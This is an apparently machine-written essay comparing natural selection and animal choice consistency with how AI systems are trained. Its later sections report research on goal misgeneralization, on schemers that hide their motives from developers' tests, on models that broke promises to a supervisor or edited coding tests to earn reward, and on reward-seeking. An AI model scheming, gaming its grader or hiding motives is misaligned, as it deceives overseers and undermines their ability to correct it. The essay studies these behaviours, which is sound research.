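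When the food moved from time to time, agents that combined aspirations with expectations scored 2,846, against 840 for agents rewarded only for food. The food-only agents had come to value the old location so highly that they stayed there long after the food had gone. But the advantage depended on setting the aspiration level well. In a larger grid, where reaching the food sent an agent back to its starting point, some agents with high aspirations came to dislike the starting point so much that they began to avoid the food.

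These results fit the conjecture, because the agents were simple learners that otherwise explored mostly at random. If they had explored more effectively, a substitute reward would presumably have had less to correct.

Other researchers have pointed out limits to the approach. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that when engineers adjust a reward by trial and error, it may work less well with learning methods other than the one they used. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that when agents evolve together, each one's behaviour affects the fitness of the rest. The best reward function can then keep changing.

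Language models can now write and revise reward functions. In *R^2E* (2026), a model combines parts of the two best reward functions found so far and makes small changes to the result, imitating sex and mutation. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that an automated search found better rewards than the originals for several simulated machines, but not consistently for a humanoid robot.

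In one respect, most of these experiments make fitness an easier goal to pursue than it is in nature. A simulated bird with the designer's reward learns immediately that eating a worm has raised its score, while animals get no such signal about their descendants. Programmers can supply even more information. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for every birth and −1 for every death, weighted by the genetic similarity between the learner and the agent that was born or died. A computer can easily calculate this similarity.

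### Inherited goals and inherited behaviour

The researchers built all these agents to maximize a reward, so the experiments test which goal selection favours in an agent that already pursues one, not whether selection produces goals at all. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that any formal theory of goals must include a theory of how evolution produces them. A search through reward functions leaves out most of that process because it starts with an agent that can already learn and plan.

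Sorg acknowledges that searching all possible designs, including agents that do not maximize a reward, would find an agent at least as good as the best reward maximizer. He argues that excluding those other agents loses little, because a sufficiently complicated reward function can produce any behaviour. Suppose a table lists one action for every situation, and an agent receives 0 for taking the listed action and −1 for any other. An agent that maximizes this reward will follow the table exactly, whatever it believes about the consequences.

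This defends the method as a way to design agents, but it makes maximizing a reward a poor test of whether an agent has clear goals. An agent following the table would maximize its reward perfectly and still have only a collection of habits. The bird experiments partly avoid this problem because their reward functions had only a few adjustable weights, on things such as eating and variety, and the agent had to work out what to do.

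Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence on whether it is better to inherit goals or behaviour. They compared agents that inherited only a reward function with agents that inherited a trained network for choosing actions and adapting to each new task. When the controls stayed the same, the best of the inherited networks did better, because the reward-only agents had to learn how to move in every lifetime. But when the researchers reversed the controls, so that left became right and up became down, the inherited networks did poorly. The inherited reward still worked because it depended on the results of the agent's actions, not on which controls it used.

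This suggests that selection would favour inherited behaviour while bodies and surroundings stay the same, and inherited goals when these vary in ways an animal can learn to handle. However, Zheng and colleagues trained the two kinds of agent separately, not in a single search where goals and behaviour could evolve together, so the experiment does not show which mixture selection would produce.

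## Whether evolved animals choose consistently

An animal that does not maximize fitness might still be an agent with a clear goal if it consistently pursued something else. Researchers can test this without knowing what the animal wants by offering it the same few options in different combinations. If it has one stable goal, its choices should be consistent across those combinations.

### What a single goal requires

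Economists represent a stable goal with a utility function, which gives each option a number, and expect the agent to choose the option with the highest number. The agent's preferences must therefore be transitive. If it prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it must also prefer *a* to *c*, because *u*(*a*) > *u*(*b*) and *u*(*b*) > *u*(*c*) imply *u*(*a*) > *u*(*c*). An animal that instead preferred *c* to *a* could spend effort swapping *c* for *b*, *b* for *a* and *a* for *c*, and end up with what it had at the start.

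A single utility function also requires independence of irrelevant alternatives. The choice between *a* and *b* should not depend on whether a less attractive option *c* is available, because adding *c* does not change the utility of *a* or *b*.

Real animals rarely make the same choice every time, so researchers restate these conditions as probabilities. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, describe two versions of independence. Suppose an animal chooses *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40%. When *c* is added, it chooses *c* 20% of the time. The strict version, the constant-ratio rule, requires *a* and *b* to keep the same ratio, at 48% and 32%. The weaker version, called regularity, requires only that the animal choose neither *a* nor *b* more often than before.

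All these conditions assume that the animal and the options stay the same. A diner who prefers lamb to coffee before dinner and coffee to lamb afterwards is not inconsistent.

### Bees, jays and slime moulds

In 1994 the biologist Sharoni Shafir offered honeybees artificial flowers that differed in the amount of nectar they held and the length of the tube leading to it. Some of the bees had intransitive preferences.

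In 1997, Thomas Waite tested 12 gray jays, which store food for the winter, in a Canadian park. He published the results in 2001. The birds could take one raisin from 28 cm inside a wire tube, two from 42 cm or three from 56 cm. Going deeper presumably made it harder to escape a predator. Each bird chose 50 times between each pair of options.

| Options | Average share of choices for the smaller, nearer reward | Range across the 12 birds |
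|---|---|---|
| One raisin or two | 71% | 56–86% |
| Two raisins or three | 82% | 72–100% |
| One raisin or three | 48% | 32–60% |

Every bird chose one raisin over two, and two over three, more than half the time. A bird with a fixed value for each option should then have chosen one raisin over three at least as reliably, but none of the 12 showed a significant preference for the one raisin. Birds could produce this pattern by taking the safer reward unless the other is much larger. A bird following that rule compares the two rewards on offer without giving either a value of its own.

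In a 2011 study, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested a slime mould, a single-celled organism with no nerve cells. It avoids light, so they offered it foods that differed in quality and exposure to light. Its preferences between pairs of foods were transitive. But when they added a third, poorer food, the slime mould chose one of the original two more often, which violates independence. So even an organism this simple can judge a food by comparing it with the others on offer.

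### Changing preferences

An animal's choices can look intransitive because its preferences change from moment to moment. Suppose a jay spends equal time in three moods, and ranks three options *abc* in the first, *bca* in the second and *cab* in the third. It will choose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, each two thirds of the time, although its preferences are transitive in every mood.

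Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most reported violations may be of this kind. They use a test that allows for changing moods. An animal with transitive preferences can choose *c* over *a* only when it also prefers *b* to *a* or *c* to *b*. So however much its preferences vary, its choice probabilities must satisfy:

*P*(*a* over *b*) + *P*(*b* over *c*) − *P*(*a* over *c*) ≤ 1

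By this test, Waite's average jay should have chosen one raisin over three at least 53% of the time, so 48% is only slightly too low. Some birds were much further off. One bird chose one raisin over two 78% of the time and two over three every time. It should therefore have chosen one over three at least 78% of the time, but it did so only 48% of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues criticize the statistical tests that Shafir and Waite used, partly because both researchers tested each pair of options separately. Their reanalysis still found significant violations in four of Waite's 12 jays, far more than chance would normally produce. They found fewer violations when they asked 18 students to choose repeatedly between gambles from three sets. Only one student violated the condition significantly, in two of the sets.

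The results from the four jays are not conclusive, because the test assumes that a bird has the same mixture of moods for every pair. Each jay made all 50 choices between one pair before moving on to the next, so its mood could have differed between pairs. Waite varied the order of the pairs across birds, which should balance out such differences in the averages but not in an individual bird's results.

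### Hungry and well-fed birds

Experimenters can also change an animal's preferences by accident. They can describe the options to a human volunteer, but an animal usually has to learn about them by eating the food. If one set of options provides more food than another, the animal will be less hungry by the time it chooses.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this explanation with European starlings. The birds chose between a larger reward after a longer wait and a smaller one after a shorter wait, and both provided the same amount of food per second of waiting. A third option, the decoy, provided half as much per second. Its rewards were large in one version and small in the other, so birds trained with the large-reward version ate more overall.

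The six starlings that experienced this difference in intake tended to prefer the larger of the two main rewards more strongly when offered the decoy that left them hungrier. In one of the comparisons, their choices violated both regularity and the constant-ratio rule. Six others received extra food to make up the difference, and their preferences did not change detectably. In a separate experiment without a decoy, feeding starlings different amounts produced the same change in preference.

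Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that similar differences could explain earlier results. In one experiment, hummingbirds chose between two kinds of artificial flower, supplying 81.9 and 92.0 joules per second. When researchers added a poorer flower that supplied 59.5, the birds' preference for the richest flower increased. If the birds made a fifth of their visits to the poorest flower and split the rest equally between the other two, their average intake would have fallen by about 6%, which might have made the richest flower more valuable to them.

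Another experiment by Waite had a similar problem. Jays took greater risks for a larger reward if their earlier choices had all been between single raisins. But those birds had collected only about 25 raisins before the final test, compared with about 62 for the others.

The starling experiment shows that hunger can cause an apparent violation, but with only six birds in a group, it could easily have missed a small direct effect of the decoy. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that changes in an animal's energy reserves explain every inconsistency. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose more consistently when they were hungry, and that one well-fed monkey had several cycles in her preferences, so some inconsistency may occur because the choice does not matter much to the animal.

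### Food that may not last

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal can violate both transitivity and independence while maximizing its rate of food gain, even if its hunger never changes. In their model, foods can disappear and reappear, so the options present now provide information about what will be available soon.

In a model of this kind, the best food to eat first is the one with the highest value of:

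*eᵢ* − *γhᵢ* + *V*(*i*, *S*)

Here *eᵢ* is the energy in food *i*, *hᵢ* is the time needed to eat it, and *γ* is the animal's best long-run rate of gain, so *γhᵢ* is what the time is worth. *V*(*i*, *S*) is the value of the opportunities the animal can expect after eating *i*, and it can change with the set *S* of foods present now. If these later opportunities did not depend on the present options, every food would have a fixed score of *eᵢ* − *γhᵢ*, and the animal's choices would be transitive.

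A simplified example with fixed times shows how this leads to a cycle. A shorebird finds some of the foods below and will find nothing else for an hour, so it wants to get as much energy from them as it can.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes until it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crab | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Snail | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Fish | 8 | 6 | 3 |

- With a crab and a snail, the bird should eat the crab first. The snail will still be there afterwards, for a total of 7. If it ate the snail first, the crab would escape.
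- With a snail and a fish, it should eat the snail first and then the fish, for a total of 10. If it started with the fish, it would lose the snail.
- With a crab and a fish, it can eat only one of them, so it should choose the fish.

The bird chooses crab over snail, snail over fish and fish over crab. It also violates independence, since adding a fish to the crab and snail makes it start with the snail instead of the crab. This happens because the best plan with all three foods present is to eat the snail and then the fish.

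The inconsistency disappears when we consider the bird's whole plan instead of its first bite. It always chooses the available meal with the most energy, and it ranks the possible meals consistently: snail and fish, fish alone, crab and snail, crab alone, then snail alone. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis similarly found the model unsurprising, because there are more than three options once their chances of appearing and disappearing are included.

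Like Sorg's reward functions, a complicated enough redescription of the options can fit any behaviour, so it has to predict something new. For example, if the crab would stay for seven minutes, the shorebird should eat the fish first and then the crab, and if the fish would stay for five, the bird should eat the crab first. Latty suggested testing the theory by training animals to look for foods with different probabilities of disappearing.

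This model probably does not explain Waite's results. He replaced the raisins after every visit, so a jay that passed over an option could always have it next time. The jays may still have chosen as though food might disappear, because in the wild it usually does. If so, they were executing an adaptation in conditions it does not suit, and their behaviour would be inconsistent in the experiment even if the same rule worked well in the wild.

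*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016) argues that even when every option remains available, an agent that can judge values only roughly may do better if an unchosen option influences its decision. The best design for an agent with limited knowledge may not give each option a fixed value, as with Samuelson and Swinkels's hunter and his uneaten steak.

### Risks that everyone shares

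Selection can also favour choices that look irrational when good and bad years affect a whole population at once. Suppose an insect breeds once a year and then dies. Individuals leave an average of 3 offspring in good years and 0.3 in bad years, and the two alternate. The arithmetic mean is 1.65, but the population shrinks because it is multiplied by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 every two years. Its yearly growth factor is the geometric mean, √0.9, or about 0.95.

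A type that always leaves 1.1 offspring grows, although its average is much lower. If each type started with 1,000 insects, after 20 years the first would have about 350 and the second about 6,700.

This depends on all the insects having good and bad years together. If each insect of the first type instead had an independent, equal chance of leaving 3 offspring or 0.3, a large population of them would average about 1.65 every year and easily outgrow the second type.

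*Agents and Goals in Evolution*, by Samir Okasha, examines how far evolution and rational choice can diverge. According to Birch's 2019 review, Okasha finds many supposed examples of evolved irrationality unconvincing. One can often remove the apparent irrationality by describing the options more carefully or by choosing a better utility function, such as one that includes benefits to relatives. But he regards shared risk as a real exception.

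His example, taken from Robson, is a choice between two lotteries. The first gives 9 offspring or 1 with equal probability, and the second gives 8 or 1. Anyone who wants more offspring should choose the first, because its prizes are as good or better at the same odds. But suppose that in each generation everyone who chooses the first lottery gets the same result, while each individual who chooses the second gets an independent draw. In the long run, the first type then grows by a factor of √(9 × 1) = 3 per generation and the second by (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5, so selection favours the worse lottery.

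Selection does not even favour choosing that lottery every time. By the same calculation, a type whose members each chose the first lottery with a probability of one in seven would grow by about 4.54 per generation, slightly more than the 4.5 for always choosing that lottery. Selection would therefore favour a design that leads genetically identical animals to make different choices in identical situations.

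No utility function that depends only on an individual's own number of offspring, and always rises with it, can explain a preference for the second lottery. Birch describes this as a conflict of interest between the gene and the organism that carries it. The gene's long-run growth depends on avoiding shared disasters, while the individual would expect more offspring if it took the risk. The animal's preference could still be stable, and an observer who knew that it avoided risks shared with the rest of its kind could predict its choices well.

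There is little evidence that real animals distinguish between the two kinds of risk. Robson and Samuelson have suggested that people fear epidemics and plane crashes more than bad diets and car accidents because risks beyond a person's control tended to be shared in the past. Birch finds the idea tantalizing but says it needs to be tested with experiments.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

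Some theorists have recently argued that selection dealt with shared risk by making people pessimistic. They assume that people judge an option by its average effect on things like survival and fertility, because its effect on the long-run growth of a family line is too hard to work out. But the average overstates long-run growth, which is roughly *m* − σ²/(2*m*) if the number of offspring has mean *m* and a small variance σ² from year to year.

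A creature could correct this error by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability justifies. The insects that leave 3 offspring or 0.3 would need to weight bad years at about 76% instead of 50%, since 0.76 × 0.3 + 0.24 × 3 is about 0.95.

Herders in northern Kenya make choices that fit this idea. Goat herds grow about three times as fast as camel herds, even after allowing for the many goats that die in droughts, but herders who can afford camels usually keep both. By one estimate, households with mixed herds made up mostly of camels have a nearly 70% chance of lasting in the long term, compared with 0.4% for those with only goats. However, the herders may keep camels because they understand droughts, so their choice is not good evidence for an inherited bias.

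Pessimism of this kind also cannot explain a preference for the lottery with prizes of 8 and 1. The two lotteries have the same odds, so any fixed weighting of good and bad outcomes ranks the one that pays 9 higher. A creature would have to be more pessimistic about shared risks than about private ones to prefer the other. In experiments, people often give too much weight to small chances of both winning and losing, but pessimism explains only the excess weight on losing.

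If the argument is right, people violate a standard axiom of rational choice called independence, which requires that adding the same outcome to two gambles not change which is better. (This is different from independence of irrelevant alternatives.) But a pessimist who always used the same weights would give each gamble a single value, and so would choose transitively. Violating independence therefore doesn't by itself show that someone lacks a stable goal.

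### Messy agents and misdescribed ones

Animals pass many tests of consistency. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* reports no violations of transitivity when mice chose between rewards of different sizes or probabilities. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports that male flies ranked females from different inbred strains in a consistent order, and that their preferences helped them have more offspring.

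The mouse test was easy, because a larger reward is better than a smaller one on any reasonable scale. The bees, jays and slime moulds had to weigh one thing against another, such as food against danger. An animal without a single scale of value is most likely to be inconsistent in trade-offs like these.

Transitive choices between pairs of items are also weak evidence of a utility function, because they do not show how an animal trades one good against another as the amounts change. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* describes a stricter test that varied the amounts, and the worms passed it.

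The same species also chose inconsistently in a different test. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, about twice as many worms went to one odour as to another. When researchers added a third odour, which attracted only about 10% of the worms, about twice as many went to the second odour as to the first. Hunger is unlikely to explain this reversal, because the worms did not need different training that involved eating to learn about the options.

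The researchers traced the effect to single sensory neurons, in which one odour changes the response to another. This is good evidence that the choice is controlled by a mechanism that depends on the situation, rather than by a fixed value for each odour. But the effect may be a failure of perception, since a worm that consistently wanted the best food would also go to the wrong place if one smell disguised another.

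The starling results are weak evidence for messy agency, because the birds' preferences changed with hunger, and a creature with a stable goal should also take hunger into account. The models of disappearing food and shared risk provide no evidence for it, because the animals in them follow a consistent policy that an observer could discover by looking at more than one choice or individual. The slime moulds and the four inconsistent jays are better evidence, because their choices fit a rule that compares the available options with each other. But such a rule may still be quite predictable, and the departures from a stable ranking were often modest.

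Most of these experiments compare foods with one another, or food with danger, so they do not show whether an animal trades food against mates, or mates against the safety of its young, at constant rates throughout its life. An animal could rank foods consistently and mates consistently but have no stable way of choosing between eating and mating. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, complains that tidy concepts of rationality leave out much of the "messy and complex nature of agency in nature".

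## What the comparison implies for trained AI systems

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour by hand. An automatic process adjusts the weights of a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of these adjustable numbers, until the network's outputs score well. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes this as choosing a cost function and tuning the network's parameters to minimise it. Natural selection also produces capable agents by keeping whatever scores well, so people who worry about advanced AI often cite it as a precedent, though they disagree about how much it proves.

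### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses evolution to counter the common hope that developers can make an AI friendly by repeatedly selecting friendly responses. As Hanson (2025) paraphrases the argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, knowing that selection or training produced a mind reveals little about what it will want in other conditions. Someone studying our distant ancestors, for instance, could hardly have foreseen their descendants' taste for ice cream, for sex with contraception or for sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. Soares added in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI could be dangerous without hating people.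 If it did not care about them and used the world's resources for its own ends, they would tend to die as a side effect.

The book argues that selecting for something need not produce a creature that wants it, and that what the creature wants instead is hard to predict. Sucralose is better evidence for the first claim than for the second. Someone who knew what our ancestors ate could have guessed that people would like sweet things, even without foreseeing that chemists would separate sweetness from calories.

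In a forum discussion about whether humans are evolution's "winners", one commenter defended two narrower claims. The first is that a learning algorithm that rewards X will not necessarily produce a model that explicitly desires X. Every animal is an example, though usually a trivial one, because most animals have no idea what fitness is. The second is that this holds even if the model fully understands X and knows the algorithm created it. The commenter thought humans were the only example of the second.

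One example is enough to support the second claim, which is only that understanding does not guarantee desire. But humans are weak evidence of how often agents understand what they were selected for without desiring it, because people have understood natural selection for about six generations, and nearly all the selection that shaped their desires happened before that.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the human case provides no evidence about AI. Jacob Cannell had defended evolution's record by counting copies of human genes, but Pope accepts that human values differ almost completely from fitness and attributes this difference to features peculiar to evolution. Selection gives a brain some built-in rewards, but the brain then learns for decades without further correction from selection. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation,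 while selection adjusts the genome once. Pope argues that to reproduce this situation, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective left out what the developer wanted, give it billions of times more optimization power than the process that designed it, and leave it unsupervised.

He also objects to describing people as a system that evolution trained in one environment and deployed in another. Brains keep learning throughout life, and a child born today grows up with cheap sugar from the start. On his account, ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs of the same design.

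One reply instead compares evolution to the whole field of AI research, which designs training methods, and one person's learning to a single training run. People's values also differ from whatever would maximize the rewards their brains produce. For example, most people who hear that heroin is intensely pleasurable do not want to try it. Others defend the comparison only as a way to notice what could go wrong in training, and say researchers should then study training directly.

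### How selection and training differ

| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What an update changes | A genome, which builds a body and a learning brain | The weights of the network that acts |
| What an update depends on | How many offspring whole lives produce | Scores for particular outputs |
| Situations covered | Those that ancestors happened to meet | Those that developers include |
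| Chance to inspect and adjust | None | Developers can test the model and change its data or rewards |
| Whether the selected system can know what selection favours | Only humans, and only recently | Yes, from text it learns from early in training |

The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how the cost *L* would respond to a small change in each weight *wᵢ*, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost:

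*wᵢ* ← *wᵢ* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*wᵢ*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Selection has no such list of directions. Suppose a process changes all *n* weights at random, each by an amount with standard deviation *σ*, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. On average, each trial moves the network *σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A gradient step of the same length, about *σ*√*n*, is entirely in that direction, so it goes about 2.5√*n* times as far. That is about 2,500 times as far with a million weights and 79,000 times as far with a billion.

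These figures assume very small steps. Real populations also do better than a single series of random trials, because they test many variants at once and sexual reproduction recombines them. The two processes move in the same direction on average as long as the measure of success stays fixed. Kaj Sotala denies that it stays fixed in natural selection.

Reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores what a model does, is closer to natural selection. If a model works on a program for hours and the grader only marks it pass or fail, the mark supplies at most one bit of information about thousands of actions. Natural selection likewise depends on the overall result of a whole life. But reinforcement learning can adjust every weight to make the actions in a successful attempt more likely, and it can do this after every batch of attempts.

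The last row of the table matters most for interpreting the biology. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, including descriptions of how companies train and grade language models, so it can represent graders before any grader scores it. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, valuing only descendants is the best design for an agent with full understanding, and a language model comes closer to full understanding than any animal does.

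### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created a machine version of the mismatch between what evolution selects for and what humans want. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

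When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, that got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

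Varying the coin's position during training removed most of the error. Placing it at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it and run to the end, and more variation helped further. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a simulated mouse learned to go to the corner where the cheese always was. That habit was harder to remove, and lasted until the cheese appeared across quite a large region during training.

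These results both weaken and support Pope's argument. Gradient descent directly trained the network that acted, with no genome or separate learner in between, and the network still acquired a goal that differed from the reward. So a mismatch can arise without evolution's two-level arrangement. But the researchers could see the error and mostly correct it with a small change to the training levels, which nobody could do for our ancestors.

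The error came from the training levels, not from weak selection. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that ran right scored as well as one that pursued the coin. More training on the same levels would not have favoured pursuing the coin. The kibbutz children's avoidance of one another has a similar explanation, since among their ancestors, children who grew up together were nearly always kin.

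The agents' goals were also less clear than "run right" suggests. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another whose estimates of future reward guided the first during training. The estimates were highest at the end wall, and seeing a coin had no discernible effect on them. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there. Its actions therefore favoured moving right over staying at the wall, where its estimates were highest, and neither component favoured the coin.

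Another agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting whenever they appeared. Langosco and colleagues tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that displayed its inventory. Its pursuit of surplus keys resembles people's appetite for sugar in a modern diet, and its pursuit of the pictures resembles the beetles' attempts to mate with beer bottles.

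### Which motives training can favour

The CoinRun agent had no way to know that it was being scored. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris consider systems that do know in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They start from the principle that a pattern of computation inside a model gains influence if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. They then ask which motives would do best by this standard, and find three kinds:

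- Fitness-seekers want selection itself or something that directly causes it, such as reward. A model that wanted its present motives to keep their influence after release would also be a fitness-seeker.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, and seek selection because it will give them the power to get it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one kind of task and flattering the user in another, which together earn as much reward as seeking it directly.

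In the terms used for animals, a fitness-seeker is a fitness-maximizer, and a kludge is a messy adaptation-executor. A schemer has a clear goal other than fitness, but unlike any animal, it knows it is under selection and acts on that knowledge.

All three would behave identically in training if each did whatever earned the most reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, explains why the motive still matters. A model that cheats on coding tests because it wants reward may find new ways to get reward when they become available, while a model that has picked up a habit of cheating on such tests probably will not.

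Varied training selects against kludges. Each time a kludge has no useful motive for an unfamiliar task, but the model can work out what would earn reward, training strengthens the more general motive. However, kludges are faster, because a habit takes less computation than reasoning about selection, and they may be sufficient if developers use only a few kinds of grader. Schemers might lose influence by taking risks for their long-term goal, but there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward.

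Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to produce the fittest motive automatically. Many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because the models never tried them and training had nothing to strengthen. Their behaviour stays close to what they learned from text. Natural selection has the same limitation, since it can only spread variants that exist.

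Developers also select models by inspecting them. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward will accept and reveal itself. A schemer, or a model that wants to keep its influence, will refuse, so developers who remove only the models that accept may keep those that are better at hiding their motives. Developers can inspect and adjust models, as Pope points out, but this helps only as far as they can recognise what they find.

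The model also leaves out a good deal, as acknowledged in the follow-up, including how a system's motives might change when the system reflects on them and how culture, which explains a large part of human motivation, might shape them.

### Testing whether models follow the grader

Moving the coin could not show whether an agent wanted the coin or the reward, because reaching the coin always brought reward. Researchers face the same problem with language models whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. They could tell a model that the grader rewards something else, but a capable model may recognise this as a test.

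In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way around this. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave models false beliefs by training them further on invented news articles, memos and textbooks.

1. They wrote about 4,600 documents describing a grader that rewards one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and as many describing another authority that prefers the opposite style. The other authority was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.
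2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how much more often each style appeared when the grader was the one that preferred it.

The documents described what each authority preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences. The two authorities had to have opposite preferences because a model that learned only that the grader liked single quotation marks might infer that users liked them too.

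Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, whichever authority opposed it. When neither authority was the grader, the preferences changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing the documents.

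In another experiment, the documents made honesty conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
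|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. By the late version, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The method also identified two models trained by other researchers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded the models for passing coding tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In the trained version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

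The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the increase was smaller and less certain. The method also cannot distinguish fitness-seekers, which pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, from schemers, which pursue it as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified the right authority. But on three of four evaluations, a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

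Anthropic, another AI company, has reported weaker effects. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a summary of the study, quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's researchers found internal activity that represented graders. Suppressing it lowered the model's reward in training, so the activity did affect behaviour. But the changes in behaviour were mostly to superficial habits of style and presentation, and the researchers saw no egregious increase in harmful tendencies. They also found that the activity was weaker in ordinary use than in training.

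### Whether errors become more consistent

A model that pursued the wrong goal would tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore gave models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

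Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were still less consistent, although about equally accurate.

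Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the networks' size reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

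Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.03 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error drops by four fifths, but incoherence rises from 25% to about 63%. Variance also does not always matter in practice, because it can sometimes be reduced by averaging. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. A model acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

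A more basic problem is that inconsistent errors do not show that an agent lacks clear goals. A strong chess player who cannot work out the best move may choose differently each time, although she always wants to win. The male beetles repeated the same mistake, so their errors would count as highly coherent by this measure, even though they came from a narrow mechanism that responded to the wrong thing. The study is good evidence about how models fail on hard problems, but weaker evidence about whether they have stable goals.

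The results are also compatible with the grader experiments. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they think the training objective did not differ meaningfully from what developers intended. They expect consistent errors to dominate when the objective does differ from what developers intended and models are capable enough, and Højmark and colleagues created those conditions.

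### What trained models suggest about organisms

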